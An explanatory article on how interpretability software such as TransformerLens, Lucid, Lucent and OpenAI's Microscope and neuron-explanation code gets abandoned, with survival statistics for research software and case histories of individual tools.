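# Why interpretability tools are abandoned, and what that costs AI safety research

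## What is interpretability tooling, and when is a tool abandoned?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. A language model such as GPT-2 turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Some of the interest in them comes from AI safety. The research group EleutherAI argues on its page *Interpretability* that people will not always be able to check whether a capable model's claims are true, and it tries to extract the model's knowledge from its activations instead.

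Researchers need software to read and change activations, and they typically publish it for free on GitHub, a website that hosts code in repositories, each holding a project's files and the history of changes to them. People call such a tool abandoned when nobody has changed the code lately, the owner has frozen it, it crashes, something better has replaced it, or its author considers it done. These conditions only partly overlap, and each needs its own evidence.

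### One experiment and the software under it

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 handles the name of a country when it completes the sentence "The capital of France is". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the activations. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, does this with one command. It relies on hooks, which its *The Hook System* defines as named positions inside the model. Data normally passes through a hook unchanged, but the researcher can attach a function that copies, alters or replaces the activation.

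Next the researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", where the expected answer is Rome. Partway through, say after the sixth layer, a hook function replaces the activation at the word "Italy" with the one saved from "France". If "Paris" becomes more probable and "Rome" less probable, the model was still using information stored at that word and layer. If nothing changes, the information had already moved to another position, or the model never used it there. Researchers call this activation patching, and they repeat it over many layers and positions to map where the information moves.

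The last step is to measure the effect. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) includes a small utility for this. Its example uses the same sentence about France and tracks the probability of "Paris" against that of "London" and "Lyon".

The researcher's own code for this might be only twenty lines long. It relies on TransformerLens, the numerical library PyTorch, the Transformers library (the company Hugging Face's collection of code for published models), the file of GPT-2's trained weights, and the Python language. Each is a dependency, meaning other software or data that the experiment can't run without, and each has its own developers and release schedule.

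### Four kinds of tooling

TransformerLens is a general library, written for use on many models and many questions. According to its README, it can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families. An architecture is the design that determines a model's layers and how they connect. The maintainers of a general library have to add new architectures, keep up with changes in dependencies, fix reported bugs, publish releases and decide how long old code should keep working. For example, TransformerLens now has two naming schemes for its hooks, so someone had to write, and must now maintain, a compatibility mode that lets experiments written with the older names run under the newer system.

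A paper repository holds the code behind one publication. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, for instance, released one with *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a paper on automating the search for circuits, which are sets of model components that carry out a behaviour together. Maintaining a paper repository is a smaller job because nobody expects new features, but a reader should be able to rerun the experiments and get the published results. That requires an exact record of dependency versions, data and settings. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for scientific software in general. They concede that neglected one-off repositories cause problems for reproducibility, but argue that losing a core mathematics library would threaten far more downstream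 work.

Hosted services run on someone else's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers send experiments written with the NNsight library to remote machines, so they don't need to own hardware large enough for the model. Its operators have to keep the servers running, pay for them, and keep them compatible with the software on users' computers. A hosted service stops working for everyone when its operators switch it off, whereas a library stays on its users' disks after its developers leave. Websites for browsing a model's internals have the same weakness as other hosted services.

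Finally, some tools are trained artefacts, which are files of learned numbers rather than programs. The most common are sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One for GPT-2 is called gpt2-small-res-jb. Example code on Smithery, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, loads it by that name and the name of the hook it applies to. The numbers in the file don't degrade, so maintenance means keeping the file online, keeping some program able to read it, and recording which model and hook it belongs to. This still depends on other people's choices, since the hook name in the example follows TransformerLens's older naming scheme.

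### Five conditions behind one word

A tool is abandoned when nobody maintains it anymore, so faults and incompatibilities go unrepaired. No database records whether anyone intends to repair the next fault, so observers rely on visible signs instead.

The most visible sign of abandonment is inactivity, meaning that no commit (a recorded change to the code) has been made for a stated period, often six months in studies. Anyone can check this in seconds, but the number of projects counted as abandoned depends heavily on the period chosen. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) counted 18,030 abandoned projects in one collection of scientific software with a cutoff of one month, and 8,010 with a cutoff of 36 months. Commits can also mislead. Automated accounts may keep updating dependencies after all the human developers have left, and people may be doing work that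 the main commit history does not show. For *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) wrote to the developers of popular projects that had gone a year without a commit. Of the 118 who replied, 17 denied that their project was unmaintained, and one of them was preparing a new version away from the main branch of the code. The history often doesn't explain why work stopped, either. Trained coders who reviewed 649 projects for *Beyond the Grave* could not establish why work had paused in 341 of them.

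An archived repository is one that its owner has made read-only. GitHub's *Archiving repositories* describes this as a way to show that the code is no longer actively maintained, and owners can reverse it. PyPI (2025), the index from which Python users install packages, has a similar marker, and archived packages can still be installed. Researchers can detect archiving by checking a single field, which usually reflects a deliberate decision. One exception is the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which archives idle repositories automatically unless an administrator opts out.

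A repository's archived flag is much better evidence that a tool is abandoned than the flag's absence is that the tool is maintained. *MALTA* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) examined 11,047 Debian packages and found 628 with archived repositories, but it warns that many abandoned repositories never receive the flag. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed developers of inactive packages, and 75.4% did not intend to announce that maintenance had ended. Only 118 of the 2,000 developers approached gave usable answers, so the exact share is uncertain. The obstacles to an announcement that respondents named, chiefly lack of time, plausibly apply to researchers too.

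A tool no longer runs when it fails to install, stops with an error, or finishes but returns wrong numbers. Checking this requires installing the tool and comparing its output with a known result, because commit dates and archive flags don't show whether it works. The result holds only for the system tested. For example, the current TransformerLens README directs users of Python 3.8 and 3.9 to an older version of the library. Wrong numbers without an error message are the most dangerous outcome for research. Dumas reports that a change in what the Transformers library returned for Llama and Qwen models caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. To catch such bugs, nnterp runs tests whenever it loads a model, checking, among other things, that activations have the expected shape and that changing one affects the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks and does not claim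 that they guarantee correctness.

A superseded tool may still run perfectly, but another tool now does its job as well or better. *Project Status Markers*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, defines a "deprecated" status for projects that are obsolete and may have a successor. In its August announcement, however, PyPI (2025) listed support only for "active", "archived" and "quarantined", the last being for unsafe packages. The evidence that a tool has been superseded is therefore usually a line in the README, if the owner wrote one, or the judgement of people who know the alternatives. In Coelho and Valente's material, 30 developers said they had stopped because a stronger competitor appeared. Yet only 8.7% of the deprecated Python packages that Zhong and colleagues identified pointed users to an alternative. Part of a busy repository can also be superseded. The TransformerLens documentation,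 for example, labels the library's original way of loading models "legacy" and treats a newer one as the default.

Some tools are finished and still work. Seventeen developers in Coelho and Valente's study described their projects as finished, and one wrote that "it achieved all its goals, and it's done." To confirm that a tool is finished and still works, an observer needs both the owner's word and a successful test. Large studies seldom have either, and *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted completed and abandoned packages together, on the grounds that the distinction was ill-defined. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues regard finished projects as occasional exceptions, since most software needs continual work to stay compatible with its environment. That seems right for a general interpretability library, which falls behind whenever a new architecture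 appears. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 could more plausibly be finished, because GPT-2 will not change.

### Eight months without a commit

The verdicts can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Headscan is a small library that plots which earlier words GPT-2 uses when processing a sentence. Its last commit was eight months ago. Its repository is not archived, it installs without trouble, and its bundled example produces the expected plot. Nobody has proposed a code change for a year and a half, but the author answered questions on the project's issue page on six days in the past three months.

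A six-month rule classes Headscan as abandoned and a one-year rule does not. Scoring systems try to be subtler. The OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated set of security checks for open-source projects, includes a "Maintained" score from 0 to 10. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, set out the formula, which adds the commits of the past 90 days to the issue activity of the project's own members and compares the total with a target of one event a week:

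$$\text{score} = \min\left(10,\; 10 \times \frac{\text{commits} + \text{issue activity}}{90/7}\right)$$

Headscan had no commits and six days of replies to questions, so it scores 4.7, which rounds to 5. If its author had not answered those questions, it would score 0, the same as an archived project.

Panter and Eisty's score gives most weight to recent code changes. It multiplies a project's development score by a factor that decays with the days since the last substantive commit, and after 240 days that factor is $e^{-240/180} \approx 0.264$. Since Headscan has received no proposed changes, the part of the score that measures responses to them drops out. What remains is development activity, with a weight of 0.55, and a popularity component, with a weight of 0.10. Even if both were otherwise perfect, the total could not exceed

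$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.264 + 0.10 \times 1}{0.65} \approx 0.38,$$

and anything below 0.40 counts as high risk.

| Test | Verdict on Headscan |
|---|---|
| No commit for six months | Abandoned |
| No commit for a year, as in Coelho and Valente | Not abandoned |
| OpenSSF "Maintained" score | 5 out of 10 |
| Panter and Eisty's score | High risk, at most 38 out of 100 |
| GitHub archive flag | Not archived |
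| PyPI status, with none set by the owner | Active |
| Installing it and running the example | Works |

None of these tests shows whether Headscan is abandoned or finished. The author may consider it complete and intend to fix whatever breaks, or may be answering occasional questions out of courtesy with no plan to touch the code again. The two cases look the same until a dependency change breaks Headscan and the author either publishes a fix or doesn't.

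### Stars, citations and status notices

Users who cannot run such checks tend to judge a tool by its popularity. GitHub users can star a repository, and three out of four developers surveyed for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) said they considered the number of stars before using a project or contributing to it. But people star projects to show appreciation or to bookmark them, as well as because they use them. Stars also accumulate over a project's life, and even an archived repository can gain more. Some stars are bought, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes repositories that use fake stars to appear popular or to spread malware.

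Among popular GitHub projects, star counts are almost unrelated to maintenance. Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, rated the maintenance of 2,927 active projects from 0 to 100 and found a rank correlation with stars of 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. One project had 50,034 stars and a maintenance rating of 8. The sample came from the 10,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, so stars could still help distinguish a known tool from an unknown one.

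Citation counts have a similar defect and are even less directly tied to use of the code, because researchers usually cite a paper for its idea or findings and may never have installed the software. The count also doesn't fall when the software breaks. Researchers sometimes cite a tool when describing its drawbacks. Dumas, for example, cites TransformerLens partly to explain that its approach requires manual work for each new architecture.

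A notice that a project is active may mean only that nobody has said otherwise. Under the Python packaging standard, a project with no stated status counts as active, so a package whose author left years ago can have the same status as one updated this morning. Notices that people do write go out of date unless somebody revises them. One example is a project that supplies status badges for other projects to display. Its README carried the "active" badge when ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories, last checked it in March 2025, but the repository had not changed since July 2023. The badges may simply need no further work, in which case the project is finished and the incorrect label is harmless. A user deciding whether to depend on it would still have to ask the maintainer.

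## How long does research software last, and how much is reused?

It is hard to tell whether a single inactive tool has been abandoned, but the commit histories of many tools show how long development usually lasts. Published figures range from 15 days to more than seven years, mostly because researchers measured different things. Code that accompanies a single paper tends to stop changing within weeks or months. Scientific software built by a team is developed for several years, slightly longer than comparable software outside science. Tools for testing the robustness of machine learning models, probably the most similar tools to interpretability libraries that have been studied, are developed for a median of about three years.

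### Reading a survival curve

Lifetimes are hard to measure because some tools are still active when a study ends. Suppose a study follows five tools. Three went inactive one, two and four years after their first commits, and the other two are still active at ages three and six. Averaging only the inactive tools gives a lifetime of 2.3 years, which is too low because it leaves out the tool that has lasted longest. Counting the active tools' current ages as their lifetimes gives 3.2 years, which is also too low because those tools haven't stopped yet.

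The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which uses each tool for as long as the study could watch it. Each time a tool goes inactive, the estimator works out what share of the tools still under observation survived that moment. It then multiplies these shares together:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of tools still active at age $t$, $d_i$ is the number that go inactive at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number under observation just before that age.

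| Age | What happens | Tools under observation | Share surviving | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A goes inactive | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 years | B goes inactive | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 3 years | C's record ends, still active | 3 | no change | 60% |
| 4 years | D goes inactive | 2 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 6 years | E's record ends, still active | 1 | no change | 30% |

When C's record ends, C is no longer counted and the estimate doesn't change. Plotting the last column against age gives the survival curve. The median lifetime is four years, the first age at which the curve is at or below one half. The fall from 60% to 30% is due to one tool out of the two still counted, so the right-hand end of a curve from a small sample is not very reliable.

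Some studies instead report the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen maximum age. They set a maximum because the curve may never reach zero. For the five tools over six years, this mean is 1 + 0.8 + (2 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.3) = 3.6 years.

### Established scientific projects

The most detailed figures come from Malviya Thakur and colleagues, whose 2025 study covers 18,247 scientific projects. They started from World of Code, a collection of nearly all public repositories, and used OpenAI's language models to sort projects by field and purpose based on their README files. They counted a project as abandoned after six months without a commit. About 64% met this definition when data collection ended in 2023.

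Over a 15-year window, the projects survived for a mean of 6.44 years. Mathematics had the longest mean (7.91 years) and computer science the shortest (5.74), although the computer science figure is uncertain because the language model classified only 40% of the projects that human raters put in that field as computer science. Survival varied more by purpose than by field. Infrastructure meant to serve several fields lasted a mean of 7.44 years, tools for one scientific domain 6.52, and code for a particular publication 3.94.

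A minority of very long-lived projects raises these means. Shape of Code's *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025) reanalyzes the same data. It estimates that, once projects are past their first year, half of those remaining go inactive in just over two years for publication-specific code, about 4.5 years for domain-specific tools and about six years for infrastructure.

Malviya Thakur and colleagues fitted a Cox proportional-hazards model to separate the factors associated with a longer project life. The hazard is the rate at which active projects become inactive, and a hazard ratio compares this rate between two otherwise similar groups. A ratio of 0.55 means the rate is 45% lower, while a ratio above 1 means projects become inactive sooner. Counts such as the number of core authors enter the model on a logarithmic scale, so their ratios are not directly comparable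 with those for yes-or-no factors.

| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, compared with publication-specific code | 0.55 |
| More packages defined in the repository | 0.57 |
| Domain-specific tool, compared with publication-specific code | 0.66 |
| More commits | 0.70 |
| More downstream projects (software that uses this project) | 0.78 |
| More core authors | 0.80 |
| Core author with a US government email address | 0.86 |
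| README mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 |
| More forks (other people's copies of the repository) | 0.96 |
| Core author with a university email address | 1.08 |
| Heavier reliance on other projects' packages | 1.12, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Later first commit | 1.86 |

Most of these results are unsurprising, since people have a reason to maintain a project that other software depends on. But the ratios don't show whether recruiting another author would help a struggling project survive. Projects that survive longer also have more time to gather commits, authors, forks and users, so the associations probably arise partly because survival increases these counts.

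The last ratio surprised Malviya Thakur and colleagues, who suggest that open-source culture may have changed drastically. Their sampling could also explain it, because they kept only projects whose last commit came after November 2018. A project begun in 2008 therefore entered the sample only if it had lasted ten years, while one begun in 2017 needed to last little more than a year. This makes older projects look longer-lived than they were as a group, and it probably inflates the average lifetimes too.

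The comparison with other software is less exposed to this problem, because both groups had to pass the same filters. For each scientific project, the researchers drew two non-scientific ones with a similar number of commits, number of authors and starting date. The scientific projects went inactive at a rate about 8% lower (hazard ratio 0.92). The difference is small. Under the fitted model, by the age at which half of the non-scientific projects have lapsed, about 47% of comparable scientific ones have too. The result did not reverse under other definitions of abandonment, up to 24 months without a commit.

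Even a small advantage counts against the common belief that scientists are unusually bad at maintaining software. Shape of Code adds that the half-lives of scientific projects fall in the same range as those of commercial products: at least three years for Google's applications, five for IBM mainframe applications and seven for Microsoft's. The comparison is loose, because commercial products are counted as ending when the company withdraws them and scientific projects after six months without a commit, but it gives no sign that research software is unusually short-lived.

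However, these results apply only to established projects, which had at least ten files, more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. Malviya Thakur and colleagues chose such filters partly to exclude code that researchers upload once and never change. When they applied them to 227,820 machine learning projects from Papers with Code, a directory linking papers to their code, only 8,547 (fewer than 4%) passed. The figure of 3.94 years for publication-specific code therefore applies only to the small minority of paper repositories with several authors and a long history of changes.

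### Fifteen days or five years

The results are very different without those filters. In *Open Source Research Software*, Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2020) measured the time between the first and last commit in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories with links to research papers. The median was 15 days for computational science, where researchers use software to model natural systems or analyse data about them, and a third of those repositories lasted less than one day. The median for computer science was five years. Another sample, drawn from papers on the preprint server arXiv and mostly about AI, had a median of eight months.

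The gap between 15 days and five years comes largely from how the researchers found the repositories. The computational science sample consists of repositories that cite a paper by its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. Many hold finished code that the authors uploaded when the paper came out. An earlier version of the study, Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues' *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019), describes a genetics repository whose commits all date from 5 September 2014. The developers may have worked on the code for years beforehand and may still maintain a private copy, but neither would show up on GitHub.

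The five-year median is weak evidence of how long researchers' own tools last. The computer science sample consists of 1,091 repositories mentioned in papers from the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and a paper can mention software that its authors had no part in writing. One of these papers, for example, measured the performance of Guava, a collection of Java libraries that Google maintains. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) found that software engineering papers contained about five links to other people's projects for every link to the authors' own repositories, and that ten papers featured Guava.

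The arXiv sample is the closest of the three to interpretability in subject. But 75% of its repositories had been active within the past year, and Hasselbring and colleagues did not account for later work on them. This is the same mistake as assuming that tools C and E stopped on the last day of the study. Eight months is therefore too low an estimate of how long those repositories would stay active.

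More recent data confirm that much paper code has a short history. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) includes 17,017 pairs of research articles and repositories in which the last commit came no later than 90 days after publication. The median time from first to last commit was 114 days. It was 53 days for code attached to preprints and 282 days for code attached to articles about software. Because this sample leaves out repositories with later commits, it can't show what share of repositories stop around publication. Shape of Code cites an older study that gives some idea of that share. In that study, 73% of 214 packages associated with papers from 2001 to 2015 had received no update since publication.

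*SemRepo* (2026), a database that connects nearly 200,000 GitHub repositories to research, includes an analysis of 20,000 repositories with links to papers. It rates 46.4% of them at high risk of being impossible to reproduce, but this rating did not involve running the code. The risk score is the share of reported issues that remain open, plus one point if the repository has fewer than two contributors and one point if it has fewer than ten commits. The high-risk repositories averaged 1.06 contributors and 25 commits, but having few contributors itself raises the score. The 46.4% is therefore a better estimate of how much paper code is small, solitary work than of how much fails to run. A smaller group, 8.3%, showed extremely low activity.

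### Robustness and fairness tools

Robustness tools serve similar purposes to general interpretability libraries, so they make a better comparison than one-off uploads or typical scientific infrastructure. They test whether a model still performs well when someone tampers with its inputs or when conditions change. Most come from academia and, like interpretability libraries, they have to keep up with changes in frameworks such as PyTorch.

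*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive (no commit to the default branch for 180 days) and one was archived. The researchers drew the sample from 11 tools in an earlier comparison and 334 other repositories, excluding tutorials, isolated scripts and code that only reproduced one paper.

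For the 27 tools that were not archived, the survival curve gives a median of 3.39 years from first commit to inactivity, with an estimated 92% still active after one year and 30% after five. The paper also gives a second set of estimates, with a median of 2.89 years and 25.5% still active after five years. The medians differ by about 180 days, probably because the second set measures time to the last commit, while the first includes the 180-day wait before a tool counts as inactive. By either estimate, development of a typical robustness tool ends after about three years.

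Six of the 22 inactive tools had a commit in 2025, so a one-year cutoff would have classed as many as 11 of the 28 tools as active. Most of the rest would still have counted as inactive under a longer cutoff, because the median inactive tool had no commits in the preceding two years.

Three of the five active tools were too new to show whether they would last. SecML-Torch had its first commit in 2023, LLMart in 2024 and ASTRA-RL in 2025. The other two, SecML Malware and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, were more than five years old, and a Linux Foundation body backs the Toolbox. CleverHans had the most stars of any tool in the study, over 6,400, but it was inactive, with its last commit in 2023. Partly for this reason, Owotogbe and colleagues want safety and compliance records to identify the exact version of any robustness tool used.

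Fairness tools, which detect or reduce bias in models, seem to do somewhat better. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. It also reports that 53% of the projects become inactive within their first three years, which would be close to the robustness result.

The 53% figure needs more caution than the robustness median, though. It appears in the abstract without a survival curve to support it. The paper also gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62 in different places, while its percentages for active, inactive and archived tools fit a total of 59.

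The higher share of active tools may partly result from a difference in method. Mim and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,003 other repositories to judge whether each fairness tool was maintained, whereas the robustness study used a fixed cutoff. The higher share may also reflect who builds the tools, since industry produced 43% of the fairness tools but only 18% of the robustness tools.

No one appears to have published a survival study of interpretability tools. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed comparable work in 2026 and named similar studies only of fairness tools and chaos-engineering tools, which deliberately cause failures to see how a system copes. The robustness figures are therefore the best available guide. If interpretability libraries behave similarly, about half will have gone six months without a commit by the time they are three or four years old, and most paper repositories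 will have done so much sooner. This estimate extrapolates from 27 tools in a neighbouring field and could be wrong in either direction.

### How much research code finds users

A short life matters less for a tool that only its developers use, and this seems to be true of much research code. Alrashedy and Binjahlan searched about 10,000 papers from eight leading software engineering conferences and journals and found 309 repositories that authors had published with their work. About a third had almost no recognition, typically no forks and at most one star. In two-thirds, no one had reported an issue or proposed a change.

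How much a repository is reused depends partly on what its authors intended it for. The 236 repositories that offered a tool had a median of six stars and two forks, and one had 2,105 stars. The 18 replication packages, meant only for rerunning a paper's analysis, had a median of one star and no forks, and none had more than four stars. These counts understate use, because a researcher can download and run code without starring or forking it. Some people did try to run the code, since 36.4% of the first issues that repositories received were about installing or building it.

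Links between papers suggest even less reuse. Of roughly 1,500 links to other people's repositories, only four explicitly pointed to a tool from another paper. Researchers usually cite a tool's paper instead of linking to its code, so actual reuse must be more common than this. Later research has built on a few tools. For example, several later research tools use GumTree, a 2014 tool for comparing versions of source code.

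Machine learning researchers appear to borrow more, at least by a looser measure. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They downloaded the papers' repositories where they could and had a language model check whether each one acknowledged earlier repositories, a sign of borrowed or adapted code. Their counts for 2025 add up to 3,366 repositories that did, out of 10,478 (32%). The share rose from 25% in 2021 to 32% in 2023, then levelled off.

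The average combines fields with very different rates. In 2025, nearly half of the repositories from the two computer vision conferences acknowledged earlier code, compared with 26% of those from the three general machine learning conferences. Counting acknowledgments is a rough way to measure reuse. It misses authors who install a library without acknowledging it, and it may include some who acknowledged a repository for its ideas without using its code.

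The top 20% of acknowledged repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements, and many of the most acknowledged belong to large, general-purpose foundation models whose developers have published the weights. These figures exclude code that nobody acknowledged, and including it would make the distribution even more uneven.

Dependencies are stricter evidence of reuse, because they show that one project's code calls another's. In the sample that Malviya Thakur and colleagues assembled, 37% of infrastructure projects had at least one other public project importing their packages, as did 26% of domain-specific tools and 11% of publication-specific projects. Some infrastructure, such as workflow management software, is useful without being imported, and this method can't detect imports by private code. But these projects had passed filters for size and activity. The share with dependents is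 probably well below 11% among the far more numerous paper repositories that failed those filters.

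## What has become of earlier interpretability tools?

No study has tracked how long interpretability tools last, so the best evidence comes from the histories of individual tools. The fullest history begins with Lucid, a library that Google released in 2018, and continues through a port to another framework and a series of forks. Two shorter histories cover a website of neuron images that OpenAI published in 2020 and code for explaining neurons that it published in 2023.

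### Lucid and the end of TensorFlow 1

The Lucid library drew pictures of what the neurons in an image classifier respond to. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and its activation is one number. Lucid's method, called feature visualization, starts from an image of random noise. The program runs the model on that image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. After many rounds, the noise turns into a picture that strongly activates the neuron, such as a dog's floppy ear. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which announced the library, compared the result to an MRI scan of a neural network. The paper also aimed to trace how detecting a floppy ear raised the model's confidence that the image showed a Labrador.

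Chris Olah, Ludwig Schubert and others wrote Lucid for TensorFlow 1, then the current version of Google's machine learning framework. They also published notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) so that readers could regenerate the images in several research articles. Readers could run the notebooks in a browser on Colab, a free Google service, without installing anything.

When TensorFlow 2 became Colab's default, Lucid's developers did not adapt the library. In the README, they told Colab users to add a line that switched a notebook back to TensorFlow 1. They also warned that Lucid was research code and that its volunteer maintainers could offer little technical support.

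The extra line stopped working when Google dropped TensorFlow 1 from Colab, which it had done by early August 2022. Doe, in *install tensorflow 1.x on colab*, didn't want to rewrite existing code for TensorFlow 2, and a reply dated 4 August suggested installing version 1.15 manually. By December this had stopped working too. That month Rashidi, in *using tensorflow 1.14.0 on colab pro*, reported that Colab could not find that version, and another user explained that Colab now ran Python 3.8, which does not support TensorFlow 2.1 or earlier. Users could still install an older Python first, but the notebooks had been meant for people who didn't want to install anything.

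Work on Lucid had probably mostly ended by the time Colab's change broke the notebooks. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/lucid* dates the last push (upload of changes to GitHub) to 6 February 2023, but a list quoted on the same page dates the last update to 19 March 2021, more than a year before Colab dropped TensorFlow 1. By January 2025 the repository was archived, with 85 issues still open and 4,683 stars.

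Someone repaired *Lucid* in a fork that works with TensorFlow 2, and gave Colab's change as the reason. But a reader who follows a link from one of the original articles still arrives at the archived version, which lacks the repair.

### Lucent's conflicting notices

Lim Swee Kiat ported Lucid to PyTorch in 2020 under the name Lucent. Such a port has to reproduce much more than the basic method of optimizing an image. Adjusting raw pixels tends to give grainy patterns, so Lucent by default builds the image from waves of different frequencies. During optimization, it also randomly shifts and rescales the image and rotates it by up to 10 degrees, which favours patterns that survive small disturbances. The final picture depends on these settings, and according to Lucent's tutorial, the process sometimes produces a plain grey image.

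Lucent also differed from Lucid in at least one calculation. A developer who forked Lucent changed how it scores a neuron against a chosen direction, to bring the score closer to Lucid's. A researcher who switched between the libraries could therefore have been maximizing a slightly different quantity without knowing it.

The evidence conflicts on whether anyone still maintains Lucent. The *torch-lucent* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, lists nine releases, including three on 21 May 2020 and the last on 1 May 2021. A developer who made another fork of *Lucent* wrote that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer worked with Colab's standard libraries, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library. Yet the front page of Lucent's documentation has a notice that the project is "under active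 development".

The two notices probably refer to different code. Tom Lieberum wrote the documentation, and its tutorial has Colab users install Lieberum's own fork, so the "active development" notice presumably referred to that fork. The notice is undated, and the tutorial still contains unfinished passages marked "TODO".

Lim's original also had some later activity. Ecosyste.ms' *greentfrapp/lucent* dates its last push to 21 March 2025, nearly four years after the last listed release, and the repository was not archived that spring. A six-month rule applied in April 2025 would have classed it as active. But pushing changes to GitHub doesn't publish a release, so people using the standard installation command could still have received the 2021 version. For them, the fork author's report that Lucent failed in Colab was more useful than the date of the last push.

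Lucid and Lucent now exist in at least six public versions: the two originals, the TensorFlow 2 fork, Lieberum's fork, the Colab repair and the fork with the changed score. A neuroscience dataset also includes its own copy of Lucent, as its *setup.py* file shows. Such a copy protects one analysis from changes to Lucent, but not from changes to PyTorch. A bug fixed in one copy also stays in all the others.

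### Microscope as a shared reference

OpenAI helped maintain Lucid, and in April 2020 it published Microscope, a website of images made with the library. The site covered every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine well-known vision models (the launch post, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives both numbers). Generating such images for a whole model can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, but users could look one up on the site in seconds.

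Every neuron also had its own web address. In the launch post's example, a researcher claims that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from layer 4b. Links to all three neurons would let a sceptical reader look at them and judge the claim. The links also showed which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher meant. OpenAI wrote on the site that the main value was in "persistent, shared artifacts to facilitate long-term comparative study", in a passage reproduced in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*.

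If OpenAI closed the Microscope site, links to it in published work would fail. The images would be easier to save because OpenAI licensed them for reuse, and people can also make new ones. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* implements the method from scratch and compares one result with Microscope's picture of the same neuron. The two images differ but clearly show the same feature.

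Other people have independently built similar collections. *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is a page from a microscope for InceptionV1 that pairs each neuron's synthesized image with the ten photographs that activate it most. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has top photographs and Lucid images for one of OpenAI's later vision models. Collections like these could replace Microscope's pictures fairly well, but a reader with an old link would still need to work out which neuron in which copy of the model it pointed to.

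### Code that explained neurons with GPT-4

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They released the explanations, the code and a viewer. The repository is called automated-interpretability.

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 text examples and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. They gave GPT-4 examples like these, with the activation at each word, and it proposed an explanation of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each word of some text. The score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

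Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and said that most of those neurons were not very interesting. It hoped that other researchers would use the released code to improve the method.

Some users had trouble running OpenAI's automated-interpretability code. One complained some months later that the demonstration notebooks did not work at all and that issues opened in May were still unresolved. The neuron data was stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and another user published a fork whose main fix was to load the data without an Azure account. Both users ran into the dependence on Azure, though two cases can't show how common the problem was. A bug in one of the functions used to run GPT-2 also made some activations differ slightly from the original model's, according to SourcePulse's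 *automated-interpretability by openai*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects.

SourcePulse listed the last commit to OpenAI's repository as a year old. The entry is undated, but the ages it gives for this and other repositories place it in 2025 or early 2026. The repository was inactive by then, whether the cutoff for inactivity is six months or one year.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models, still runs a version of the code that its founder, Johnny Lin, modified to work with newer models. Examples on Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page include explanations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Neuronpedia also distributes this version as a Python package and states on PyPI's *automated-interpretability* page that OpenAI is not officially involved.

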